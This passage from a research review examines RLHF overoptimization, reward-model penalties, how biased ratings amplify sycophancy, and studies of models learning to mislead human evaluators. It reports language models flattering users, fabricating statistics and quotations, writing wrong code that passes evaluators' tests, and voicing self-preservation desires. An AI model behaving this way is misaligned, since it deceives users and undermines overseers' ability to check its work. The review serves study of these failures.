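with both gains in standard deviations. If r is 0.8 and the chi-squared divergence is 1, a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of at least half a standard deviation. The formula promises nothing where raters reliably prefer the worse answer, because the correlation there is negative.

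The usual RLHF penalty compares the actions that two policies would take in the same situation. Laidlaw and colleagues use a penalty that can also compare the situations the policies end up in. In a simulation of diabetes care, a controller gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Human-likeness constraints have the same problem when a long series of ordinary messages adds up to a campaign of persuasion.

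The table gives the true reward (higher is better) in three of their five tests. The tomato-watering robot's proxy reward was flawed because the robot could also earn it by standing in a sprinkler, from which every plant looked watered. For a chatbot that writes a single reply, comparing actions and comparing situations are equivalent.

| Training | Chatbot | Glucose control (thousands) | Tomato watering |
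|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 16.37 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL penalty on situations and actions | same as actions | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | same as actions | −47.6 | 9.17 |

For the chatbot, having a penalty mattered far more than which penalty was used. Its true reward fell well below the base policy's without a penalty, but ended slightly above it with either KL or chi-squared. The difference between the two penalties was smaller than the variation between the KL runs. In glucose control, comparing situations mattered much more than switching from KL to chi-squared.

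These figures are for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A developer who can't observe true reward would have to guess that strength. The chatbot's "true" reward came from a larger reward model, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could exploit that model too with enough optimization.

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) propose a chi-squared penalty to address missing data. A reward model can be wrong about answers that are rare or absent in its comparisons, and a KL penalty may be too weak to limit the effect of those errors. Adding a chi-squared penalty of the same weight β lowers the limit on how many times likelier training can make an answer from exp(R/β) to roughly 1 + R/β, where R is the range of the reward. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit drops from about 22,000 to about 11.

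In one example, a base policy gives a decent answer half the time, an excellent answer once in 2,000 times, a terrible one equally often, and other poor answers the rest of the time. With 1,000 comparisons, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data. The reward model may then give the terrible answer 1 point, the decent one half a point, and everything else, including the excellent answer, zero. For β = 0.05, the best policy under a KL penalty gives the terrible answer about 96% of the time. Under the combined penalty, it does so about 0.5% of the time.

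The combined penalty has a smaller advantage over the KL penalty when the fault is common. Suppose people flatter in 5% of replies and flattery earns 1 extra point of reward. With β = 0.1, the KL penalty allows flattery in more than 99% of replies and the combined penalty allows it in about 40%, which is still eight times the human rate.

Huang and colleagues built the combined penalty into DPO with a one-line change and tested it on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4o, another language model, judged how often each system's summaries beat a baseline.

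| Penalty weight β | Passes through the data | Combined penalty | Ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The combined penalty made bad settings much less harmful. At β = 0.005, ordinary DPO collapsed, while DPO with the combined penalty barely changed. But at their best settings, the two methods differed by less than the margin of error, and at β = 0.05 the combined-penalty version also got worse by the fourth pass. The combined penalty also kept the model closer to its starting point for the same β, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of the benefit came from the penalty's shape and how much from its greater strength.

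### Limits on best-of-n

Developers can limit n in best-of-n, which has no penalty weight to adjust. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a case in which the reward model overrates a bad answer that the base policy seldom gives. If the reward model's typical error under the base policy is ε, the loss from using best-of-n instead of the best policy is at least proportional to √n · ε, until it reaches a maximum. Drawing 100 times as many samples can therefore make the minimum loss 10 times as large, even if ε stays the same.

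*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimizing an imperfect reward harder and harder must eventually reduce quality. It proposes HedgeTune, a procedure that tunes methods like best-of-n so that selection stops near peak quality. In the paper's experiments, this hedging clearly outperformed standard best-of-n with little extra computation. Hedging limits how much selection can exploit the reward model's errors, but the errors remain because the reward model is unchanged.

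### Whether better penalties reduce exploitation or delay it

A newer study suggests that there is a ceiling no penalty can raise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their mathematical model, the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For a policy that learns from M comparisons and has a KL budget of K nats, the average gain in quality is at most

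σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

Both limits follow from the fact that the best of N random draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ is typically about σ · √(2 · ln N) above average. A KL divergence of K nats is enough to choose the best of about e^K answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give the policy no information about the rest. Once K exceeds the logarithm of the number of answers in the data, additional divergence brings no further improvement and risks overoptimization.

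More comparison data therefore raises the ceiling on quality very slowly. If every answer were relevant to every prompt, 600 comparisons would support a useful KL budget of about 7.1 nats, and 300,000 would support about 13.3. That 500-fold increase in data would raise the ceiling by about 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples and recorded the highest gold score. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A curve proportional to ln M explained 99.0%, so the results for that proxy don't clearly favor either curve. They rule out anything close to steady growth with M, which explained only 57.1%. Growth was still slow when random noise reversed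 about a third of the labels.

Aouad and colleagues found the same pattern of peaks when they replaced best-of-n with an idealized KL penalty, which reweighted the 8,192 samples instead of training a new model. Reinforcement learning might behave differently because it can find answers outside those samples. The researchers leave tests with reinforcement learning and with human preferences to future work.

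In their mathematical model, the ceiling applies to any policy that learns from the same comparisons, whatever penalty it uses. A chi-squared penalty can reduce the damage when developers train too hard, as it did in Huang and colleagues' experiment, but the policy still can't learn more about quality than the comparisons show.

Developers can raise the maximum gold score by collecting new comparisons as the model changes, so that the reward model learns about the answers the model now gives. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing training into k rounds with fresh data adds β · d · ln k to the final gold score, where β and d are defined as in their reinforcement learning curve. Their calculation assumes that the new labels are correct. Ziegler and colleagues collected fresh human comparisons throughout the training of their summarizer, and it still learned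 to copy. The constant demand for new labels made quality control harder, and the researchers failed to notice in time that labelers were rewarding the copying.

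## How biased ratings make models more sycophantic

Raters may reward a chatbot for agreeing with the user, much as Ziegler and colleagues' labelers rewarded GPT-2 for copying. If raters do this, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and training then makes the chatbot agree more often.

### What raters reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this bias in 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences from the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. They then used these comparisons to fit a statistical model, which correctly predicted the rater's choice in 71.3% of new pairs. Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors that a rater would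 choose a reply, though not always the best. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful replies.

No feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but optimization can magnify even an effect this small. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the log-odds of a rater preferring one reply to another equal the difference between their scores. A reply that wins 56% of comparisons therefore scores ln(0.56 / 0.44), or about 0.24 points, higher than the alternative. Suppose people flatter in one reply out of twenty, and flattering replies score 0.24 points higher but are otherwise like the rest. The best policy under a KL penalty then flatters 37% of the time with β = 0.1 and 87% of the time with β = 0.05.

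Agreeing with the user isn't always a fault, since the user may be right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore used a language model to grade how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how often the preferred reply agreed more with the user than the other reply did, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

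| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple theory that human feedback teaches flattery because raters generally like agreement. They also cite ELEPHANT, a benchmark for social sycophancy, which found that preferred replies were only slightly more sycophantic than rejected ones in four datasets.

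The Chatbot Arena result for invalid moral claims is still worrying, because users who make such claims need correction. Chatbot Arena collects votes from ordinary users of an open website, while Community Alignment recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values. Raters may be more likely to reward agreement when they choose the answer they personally like.

Collecting more ratings helps only if the raters' errors tend to cancel out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could push many raters' judgments in the same direction, though they haven't tested this.

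### What a reward model does with the bias

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. That reward model was itself trained partly on the HH-RLHF comparisons. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, then compared the reward model's scores for convincing replies that agreed with the user and replies that corrected the user. The agreeing reply scored higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time.

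The researchers then drew 4,096 replies per misconception from a model they had instructed to be sycophantic, and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the replies kept were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always chose a truthful reply if there was one.

Results were mixed when the samples came from a model without that instruction. Choosing the best of up to 32 replies made the model less likely to adopt an answer the user had suggested or to repeat the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But just adding a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation the reward model scored made the selected replies less sycophantic.

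Claude 2, by contrast, became more likely during reinforcement learning to repeat users' mistakes and to slant its feedback toward what they wanted to hear. The same reward model can therefore reduce a kind of sycophancy in one setting and increase it in another. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

### When optimization makes sycophancy worse

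*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows exactly when optimizing a reward increases sycophancy. The paper's β is the inverse of the penalty weight used here, so the formulas below are converted.

Take a prompt in which the user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Let g(x) be 1 if reply x endorses the mistake and 0 if it doesn't. The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each reply's base probability by a weight w(x) = exp(r(x)/β), then divides by the average weight Z. The probability of endorsing the mistake changes by

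Cov(g, w) / Z,

where the covariance is taken over the base policy's replies. It is positive when endorsements tend to have larger weights than corrections. If the base policy endorses the mistake with probability p, and the average weights of endorsements and corrections are m₁ and m₀, the trained policy endorses it with probability p · m₁ / Z. Subtracting p gives the change in another form:

p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z.

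Suppose the base policy endorses the mistake 20% of the time, and every endorsement scores 1 point more than every correction. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by 7.4, so the trained policy endorses the mistake 65% of the time.

The factor p · (1 − p) is zero when the base policy never endorses the mistake, which is the case where a human-likeness constraint gives full protection.

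When the penalty is strong and optimization is therefore weak, the weights are nearly proportional to the rewards plus a constant. The change is then about

(1/β) · p · (1 − p) · (average reward of endorsements − average reward of corrections).

Light optimization increases sycophancy if endorsements score higher on average (the mean-gap condition). With β = 5 in the example above, the formula predicts an increase of about 3 percentage points.

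Average scores can mislead when optimization is stronger, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores. Suppose corrections always score 1 point, while nine in ten endorsements score 0 and the tenth is charming enough to score 3. Corrections have the higher average, and training with a penalty of β = 2 reduces the rate of endorsement from 20% to 17%. With β = 0.5, the rate rises to 58%. A developer who tested only the stronger penalty would conclude that the reward model discouraged sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which weak optimization increases sycophancy but strong optimization reduces it, because a few corrections score very highly.

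They also derive a version for best-of-n. If U(x) is the fraction of the base policy's replies that score no higher than x, choosing the best of n changes the rate of endorsement by

n · Cov(g, Uⁿ⁻¹).

As n grows, only replies ranked near the very top are likely to be chosen. If the replies that endorse the mistake are the top 20%, best-of-4 picks one of them 59% of the time. If they instead fall between the 60th and 80th percentiles, the rate rises from 20% at n = 1 to 30% at n = 3, then falls to 3% at n = 16.

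### How raters create the gap

The reward gap comes from comparisons between an endorsement and a correction, since comparing two endorsements can't show whether raters prefer endorsements to corrections. Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters prefer the endorsement in each such pair and average them. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly and there is unlimited data, this average equals the gap in mean reward.

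The average log-odds in favor of the endorsement can be negative even if raters usually choose it. Suppose 90% of endorsements each have a 60% chance of beating a correction, and the other 10% are so blatant that each has only a 1% chance. Endorsements then win about 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so light optimization would reduce sycophancy. A few comparisons that raters find easy can therefore outweigh many slight preferences for agreement. When the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters badly, the sign of the average reliably predicts whether light optimization will increase sycophancy only if the bias is large compared with the error in the fit.

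Raters may prefer a false statement because they find agreement kinder or because they share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions matter, the bias should be strongest when the person who writes a prompt also rates the replies. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on such ratings produces more sycophantic models than training on ratings from independent people, but they don't test this.

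They measured how often reward models favor agreement, using prompts that include either a user's suggested answer or an objection to the model's previous answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with three public reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, with similar results for all three reward models.

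That estimate is rough because the researchers used different instructions to produce the two sets of replies, so the reward models may have given higher scores for an encouraging style rather than for agreement itself. Some prompts also had no mistake to correct, including a question about the model's favorite color with blue as a suggested answer.

The measured gaps nevertheless predicted the results of a separate test. As n grew, best-of-n made another model more sycophantic on prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher and less sycophantic on the rest. That model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it. Because the reward models favored corrections on most prompts, improving the reward on the other prompts could help more than weakening optimization on all of them.

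### A penalty for agreeing with mistakes

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward directly. They look for the policy closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF optimum that endorses false beliefs no more often than the base policy. The solution is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses the user's false belief. For a single prompt, the penalty is

λ = max{ 0, β · ln(m₁ / m₀) }.

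In the example with the charming endorsements, no penalty is needed at β = 2. At β = 0.5, a penalty of about 0.86 points brings the endorsement rate back down from 58% to the base policy's 20%. Training can still optimize for whatever else the reward model measures.

The result is a human-likeness constraint on one behavior. Unlike an ordinary KL penalty, it guarantees that the model endorses false beliefs no more often than the base policy does.

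To use the formula, developers would need to know which prompts contain false beliefs and whether each reply endorses them. A model might evade an automatic detector by endorsing a belief indirectly, for example by mentioning only the evidence for it. Setting a different penalty for every prompt would also be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues derive a single penalty for all false-belief prompts. This penalty controls only the average rate of agreement.

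They haven't trained a model with either penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-n sampling by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward. It remains to be tested whether the proposed penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than cruder corrections do.

Replacing human raters with AI judges can reintroduce the bias in another form. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to turn values such as supportiveness and empathy into grading instructions for a judge. Its instructions for social harmony were to reward replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." They then trained copies of a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, with judges that followed these instructions or instructions promoting the opposite value.

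For all 20 values, the model trained to promote the value agreed inappropriately more often than the comparison model, with an average rate of 39.9% versus 36.9%. The difference grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 3.0 after 1,000. The researchers had selected values likely to cause this problem, and values chosen at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. The experiment shows that a well-meaning instruction can reward sycophancy, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

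### How much sycophancy comes from imitation

A constraint that keeps a model close to its base policy would prevent sycophancy only if the base policy isn't very sycophantic. Early evidence on this conflicted. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large models already agreed with users' stated opinions before RLHF, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. But when another researcher ran one of the same tests on OpenAI's base models in 2023, those models showed little or no sycophancy.

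Yao and colleagues explain much of the conflict by separating two behaviors. They tested 13 versions of openly available models, from base models to finished chatbots, on multiple-choice questions. In one test, the prompt included a claim such as "I think the answer is B." In the other, the user objected after the model answered.

A model that starts out more certain needs a stronger push to change its answer, so counting changed answers doesn't show how much a claim in the prompt influenced it. The researchers also measured how far the claim moved the log-odds between the model's own answer and the suggested one. Training after the base stage made models more certain, increasing the lead of their top answer by a factor of about 2 to 20. Finished chatbots could therefore change fewer answers without being any less influenced by the claim.

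Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt. Base models also ranked sources much as the chatbots built from them did, giving a professor more weight than a stranger who is usually wrong. In ten comparisons between claims, each repeated for several models and datasets, the same claim had the larger effect on both the base model and its chatbot in 196 of 200 cases. Some of this influence isn't sycophancy in any ordinary sense, since just mentioning that B was one of the options had at least half the effect of a professor endorsing B.

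When the user objected, however, saying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the three base models that could be tested mostly kept their correct answers, giving up no more than 20% at almost every level of certainty. The finished chatbots gave up more than half of the correct answers they were least certain of, and between 6% and 52% of those they were most certain of.

This habit began before preference training. In the Tülu 3 models, it was strongest after supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example conversations, and preference training then reduced it. In the OLMo 2 models, it grew at every stage. Yao and colleagues can't say which part of the training is responsible.

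Their finding is a problem for the KL penalty in RLHF, because developers usually measure divergence from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. If that model gives in whenever a user objects, staying close to it preserves that behavior. Tülu 3 learned mostly from examples written by other language models, so its starting point may not reflect how people respond to objections.

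Yao and colleagues mainly tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning first. They also didn't test people with the same objections, so their results don't show whether chatbots give in more often than a human adviser would. That comparison matters for a human-likeness constraint because a base model that rarely gives in is imitating people accurately only if they rarely give in too.

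### When the better answers are also the biased ones

Raters can reinforce a model's bias without sharing it. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee trained a language model to give two kinds of answers to prompts containing "can you." One kind was helpful and kept mentioning AI, whether or not it was relevant. The other was unhelpful or harmful and didn't mention AI. Anyone comparing the two would choose the first for its quality, but the recorded preference wouldn't include the reason.

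GPT-4.1 ranked the model's answers, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time, but the reward model scored the one with the word higher in 76.9% of such pairs. Human raters' comparisons were similarly lopsided. In 36% of them, the best answer mentioned AI and the worst didn't, while the reverse happened in only 1.3%.

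Before optimization, 19.4% of the model's answers mentioned AI. Reinforcement learning and DPO raised this to 100%, and best-of-16 raised it from 20% to 60%. In further tests, best-of-n also increased sexism, promotion of brands such as Tesla and Coca-Cola, and stated desires for self-preservation.

KL constraints offer little protection here. Raising the share of answers that mention AI from 19.4% to 100% requires a divergence of only ln(1 / 0.194), or about 1.64 nats. The reinforcement learning run used a penalty weight of 0.001, so this shift would have reduced the reward by less than 0.002 points. The reward model scored answers that mentioned AI about 0.6 points higher than similar answers that didn't. A much stronger penalty might have limited the spread, but it would also have limited the improvement in quality, because the model's good answers were the ones that mentioned AI.

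Better reward models didn't solve the problem. Four independent reward models scored answers lower for mentioning AI when all else was equal, but still selected such answers more often as n grew because those answers were better in other ways. Two reward models designed to resist reward hacking limited the bias to 59% and 67% during reinforcement learning, but also lost much of the quality gain. Repeatedly collecting new comparisons suppressed the bias by the fifth round, but also lowered quality.

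Hahm and colleagues built the link between bias and quality into their model, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces such a link. Best-of-16 raised the frequency of biased answers from 11% to 33% even when they were only slightly better than the others, but the bias didn't spread when the two kinds were about equally good. A similar problem could arise with sycophancy if the most fluent and considerate writers in a model's training data also tended to be the most flattering. Raters trying to reward good writing would then select for flattery too.

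### The GPT-4o rollback

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it had become too eager to please. OpenAI restored an earlier version a few days later. The software developer Simon Willison called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin" but compared a longer second one to the postmortems that engineers write after an outage.

According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to training too much on short-term feedback, specifically users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI said this new reward signal had weakened the influence of other reward models that had kept sycophancy in check.

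OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem. The company had asked testers to focus on tone and style but hadn't told them to look for sycophancy. Some testers said the model seemed slightly "off." But users had responded well in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on real users, so OpenAI went ahead with the release.

The case fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people who rate replies to their own prompts, since users who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down are doing that. It also shows that it is hard to use approval to check a system trained on approval. The A/B tests measured whether users liked the new version, and a sycophantic model is likely to do well on such a test.

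OpenAI's update is less informative about human-likeness constraints, because OpenAI hasn't published what KL penalty or budget it used, if any, or how far the update moved the model from its starting point. A constraint may have been absent or too loose, or the model may have become sycophantic while staying within a fairly strict one. By OpenAI's account, a set of competing reward models had held sycophancy back before the update.

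### Sycophancy in newer models

More recent models vary widely in how often they agree inappropriately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on about 3,300 messages written to invite unwarranted agreement. Their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models close to zero. On average, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it. The automatic grader matched the majority verdict of human graders about 92% of the time, so very small differences between models may not be meaningful.

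The low rates show that developers can make a model that rarely agrees with mistakes, at least on this test. A KL penalty wouldn't prevent this. If the base policy flattered in 5% of replies, reducing that to 0.18% would require a divergence of only about 0.04 nats, compared with 3 nats for constant flattery.

Personal information about the user can make models more sycophantic. Many chatbots now add a profile of the user or parts of earlier conversations to the prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. The rate rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of someone else had little effect, and a long series of unrelated science, math and programming questions slightly reduced agreement. When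 32,000 tokens of those questions separated the user's profile from the message, the increase shrank to 2.4 points.

These users were synthetic and the messages were designed to provoke sycophancy, so the percentages don't describe everyday conversations. But the effect of profiles suggests a gap in KL constraints. If a profile makes both the trained model and the base policy more agreeable, a KL penalty doesn't penalize the extra agreement. The study tested only finished chatbots, so it doesn't show whether base models react to profiles this way.

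## Whether approval training teaches models to mislead people

Persuading an overseer of something false seems harder to learn by accident than flattery. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF teaches models to do this. They reported that people accepted far more of the models' wrong answers after RLHF than before. A later reanalysis found serious faults in the training, which may explain part of the effect.

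### Judging answers in three to ten minutes

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens on average, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, an average of 34.

The researchers first trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to imitate 531 answers with arguments, and a programming model of the same size to imitate 2,148 reference programs. They then trained both with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes high-reward outputs more likely in small steps.

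For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments for similar questions, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This rule imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. It correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). True correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

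Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. The evaluators saw outputs for 250 questions per task and didn't know which model had produced them. They had 3 minutes for an answer, with the passage in front of them, and 10 minutes for a program, which they could run on their own tests. Few people can read 5,000 tokens in 3 minutes, so evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts than for incorrect ones.

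The table shows how evaluators' judgments changed after reinforcement learning. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
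| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. Evaluators accepted wrong outputs more often, by 24.1 percentage points on the reading task with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on programs. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than random guessing.

Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors with the trained model, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the result. Evaluators also tried at least as hard with the trained model. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension answers from both models, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

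### How wrong answers became convincing

Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the trained version did it more convincingly. One question concerned the effects of moving funds to open-access journals, which are free to read. The trained model defended the wrong answer with quotations full of fabricated statistics, including a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. An evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained model also quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, so even evaluators who checked the quotation could be fooled.

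The original model's errors were often easy to spot. In one case, its argument began by supporting answer A and ended by supporting answer B. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and their mistakes about cause and effect were harder to spot.

The trained programming model wrote incorrect programs that passed all of an evaluator's three to five tests, although it had never seen them. The original model's incorrect programs typically failed the first test. In one example, the evaluator caught the mistake in the original model's program, which passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but missed the one in the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%.

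The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so evaluators depended more on their own simple tests. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first. One problem asked whether a ticket clerk could give everyone in a line the right change. An evaluator easily noticed that the original model's program referred to positions outside the list of customers. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no such obvious error and passed five tests.

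Wen and colleagues tried to detect this behavior by training a small network, called a probe, on the model's internal activity. The probe did little better than chance, although an earlier one had almost perfectly detected bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. The new models may often have lacked any internal signal that their answers were wrong, leaving little for a probe to detect.

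### Rewarding correctness instead

Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards based on true correctness. The reading model earned a reward only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing every test. Evaluators then judged outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions.

Correctness improved this time. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong outputs increased much less than under the flawed rewards. On programming tasks, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence better matched whether the programs were correct. On reading tasks, they often answered that they were unsure, because the model was not rewarded for writing good explanations.

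This comparison suggests that the flawed rewards caused much of the misleading behavior, since both runs used reinforcement learning. It is less conclusive for the reading task, because the correctness reward ignored the argument and so would have produced less persuasive arguments even if the original reward models had been fairly accurate.

### The missing passages

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) began as an attempt to build on the reading experiment. Chandna and colleagues repeated its training with the Chatbot Arena reward model and got a similar result, with reward rising and correctness falling slightly. They then noticed that their trained models answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. Wen and colleagues' published starting model, trained only by imitation, already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

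This happened because the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before showing it to the model. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that in about 86% to 88% of the examples, the shortened passage no longer contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o could have misjudged some of them, but it chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time when it had the full passage.

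The reward models saw the question, the two options, and the model's answer and argument, but not the passage. The model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't check its answers, so the obvious way to earn more reward was to argue more persuasively. Christiano's Arthur is in the same position, since he can't work out the answer but can bluff.

Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentions these limits. An appendix does omit the passage from its list of the reward models' inputs. But it also omits the passage from the language model's inputs, even though that model received part of it, so readers could easily have taken the list as shorthand.

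To see how much the missing text mattered, Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena setting with several changes:

- They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts.
- They gave the full passage to both the language model and the reward model.
- They had the language model reason before choosing an answer, where the original had chosen first and argued afterwards.
- They rewrote the reward model's instructions, which now distinguished quotations that matched the passage from those that didn't.

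Correctness rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%. The model could now earn more reward by answering correctly, and it learned to do so.

When Chandna and colleagues cut the passages again but kept the new model and instructions, correctness stayed close to chance but no longer fell as reward rose. The new model or the new instructions must therefore have mattered too, so they go too far in their summary when they attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing information. They didn't test the model and instructions separately because each run occupied eight high-end processors for about three days.

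They also didn't show the new outputs to people. They counted reward hacking only if reward rose while correctness fell, which excludes a model that became more convincing while its accuracy stayed the same, roughly what Wen and colleagues had reported. A model that is right 72% of the time might still be very persuasive when it is wrong. Marking unverified quotations also improved the overseer, because it exposed invented quotations, one of the original model's main tactics.

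### What the two sides still dispute

Wen's team replied that the reward models' flaws were part of the design. They argued that people in a hurry can't check a long document, and that judges in earlier studies of AI debate hadn't seen the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

Wen's team also said that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts and that popular training software commonly shortens them. The researchers hadn't prompted the models to deceive, given them deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They still consider the misleading behavior unintended, but accept that people can disagree about what counts as unintended.

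Hiding the passage from the reward model is a defensible, if extreme, way to represent a hurried rater, but hiding most of it from the language model is much harder to defend, because the model then has no honest way to earn a reward. The reading experiment is therefore better evidence about models that face questions they can't answer than about RLHF in general. Such questions come up in practice, but a developer who noticed that most of the training examples were unanswerable would normally fix them.

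Chandna and colleagues agree that optimizing for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead. They say this is clear in theory and has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback, and they consider the danger plausible for future models. But they doubt that these experiments show how often models mislead people when developers train them on ratings from paid annotators.

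The programming result has held up better, mainly because nobody has rerun the experiment with the faults fixed. The experiment's code cut off roughly 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. These limits could have encouraged the model to write dense, hard-to-read programs. But most descriptions were complete, and the critics would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of the effect.

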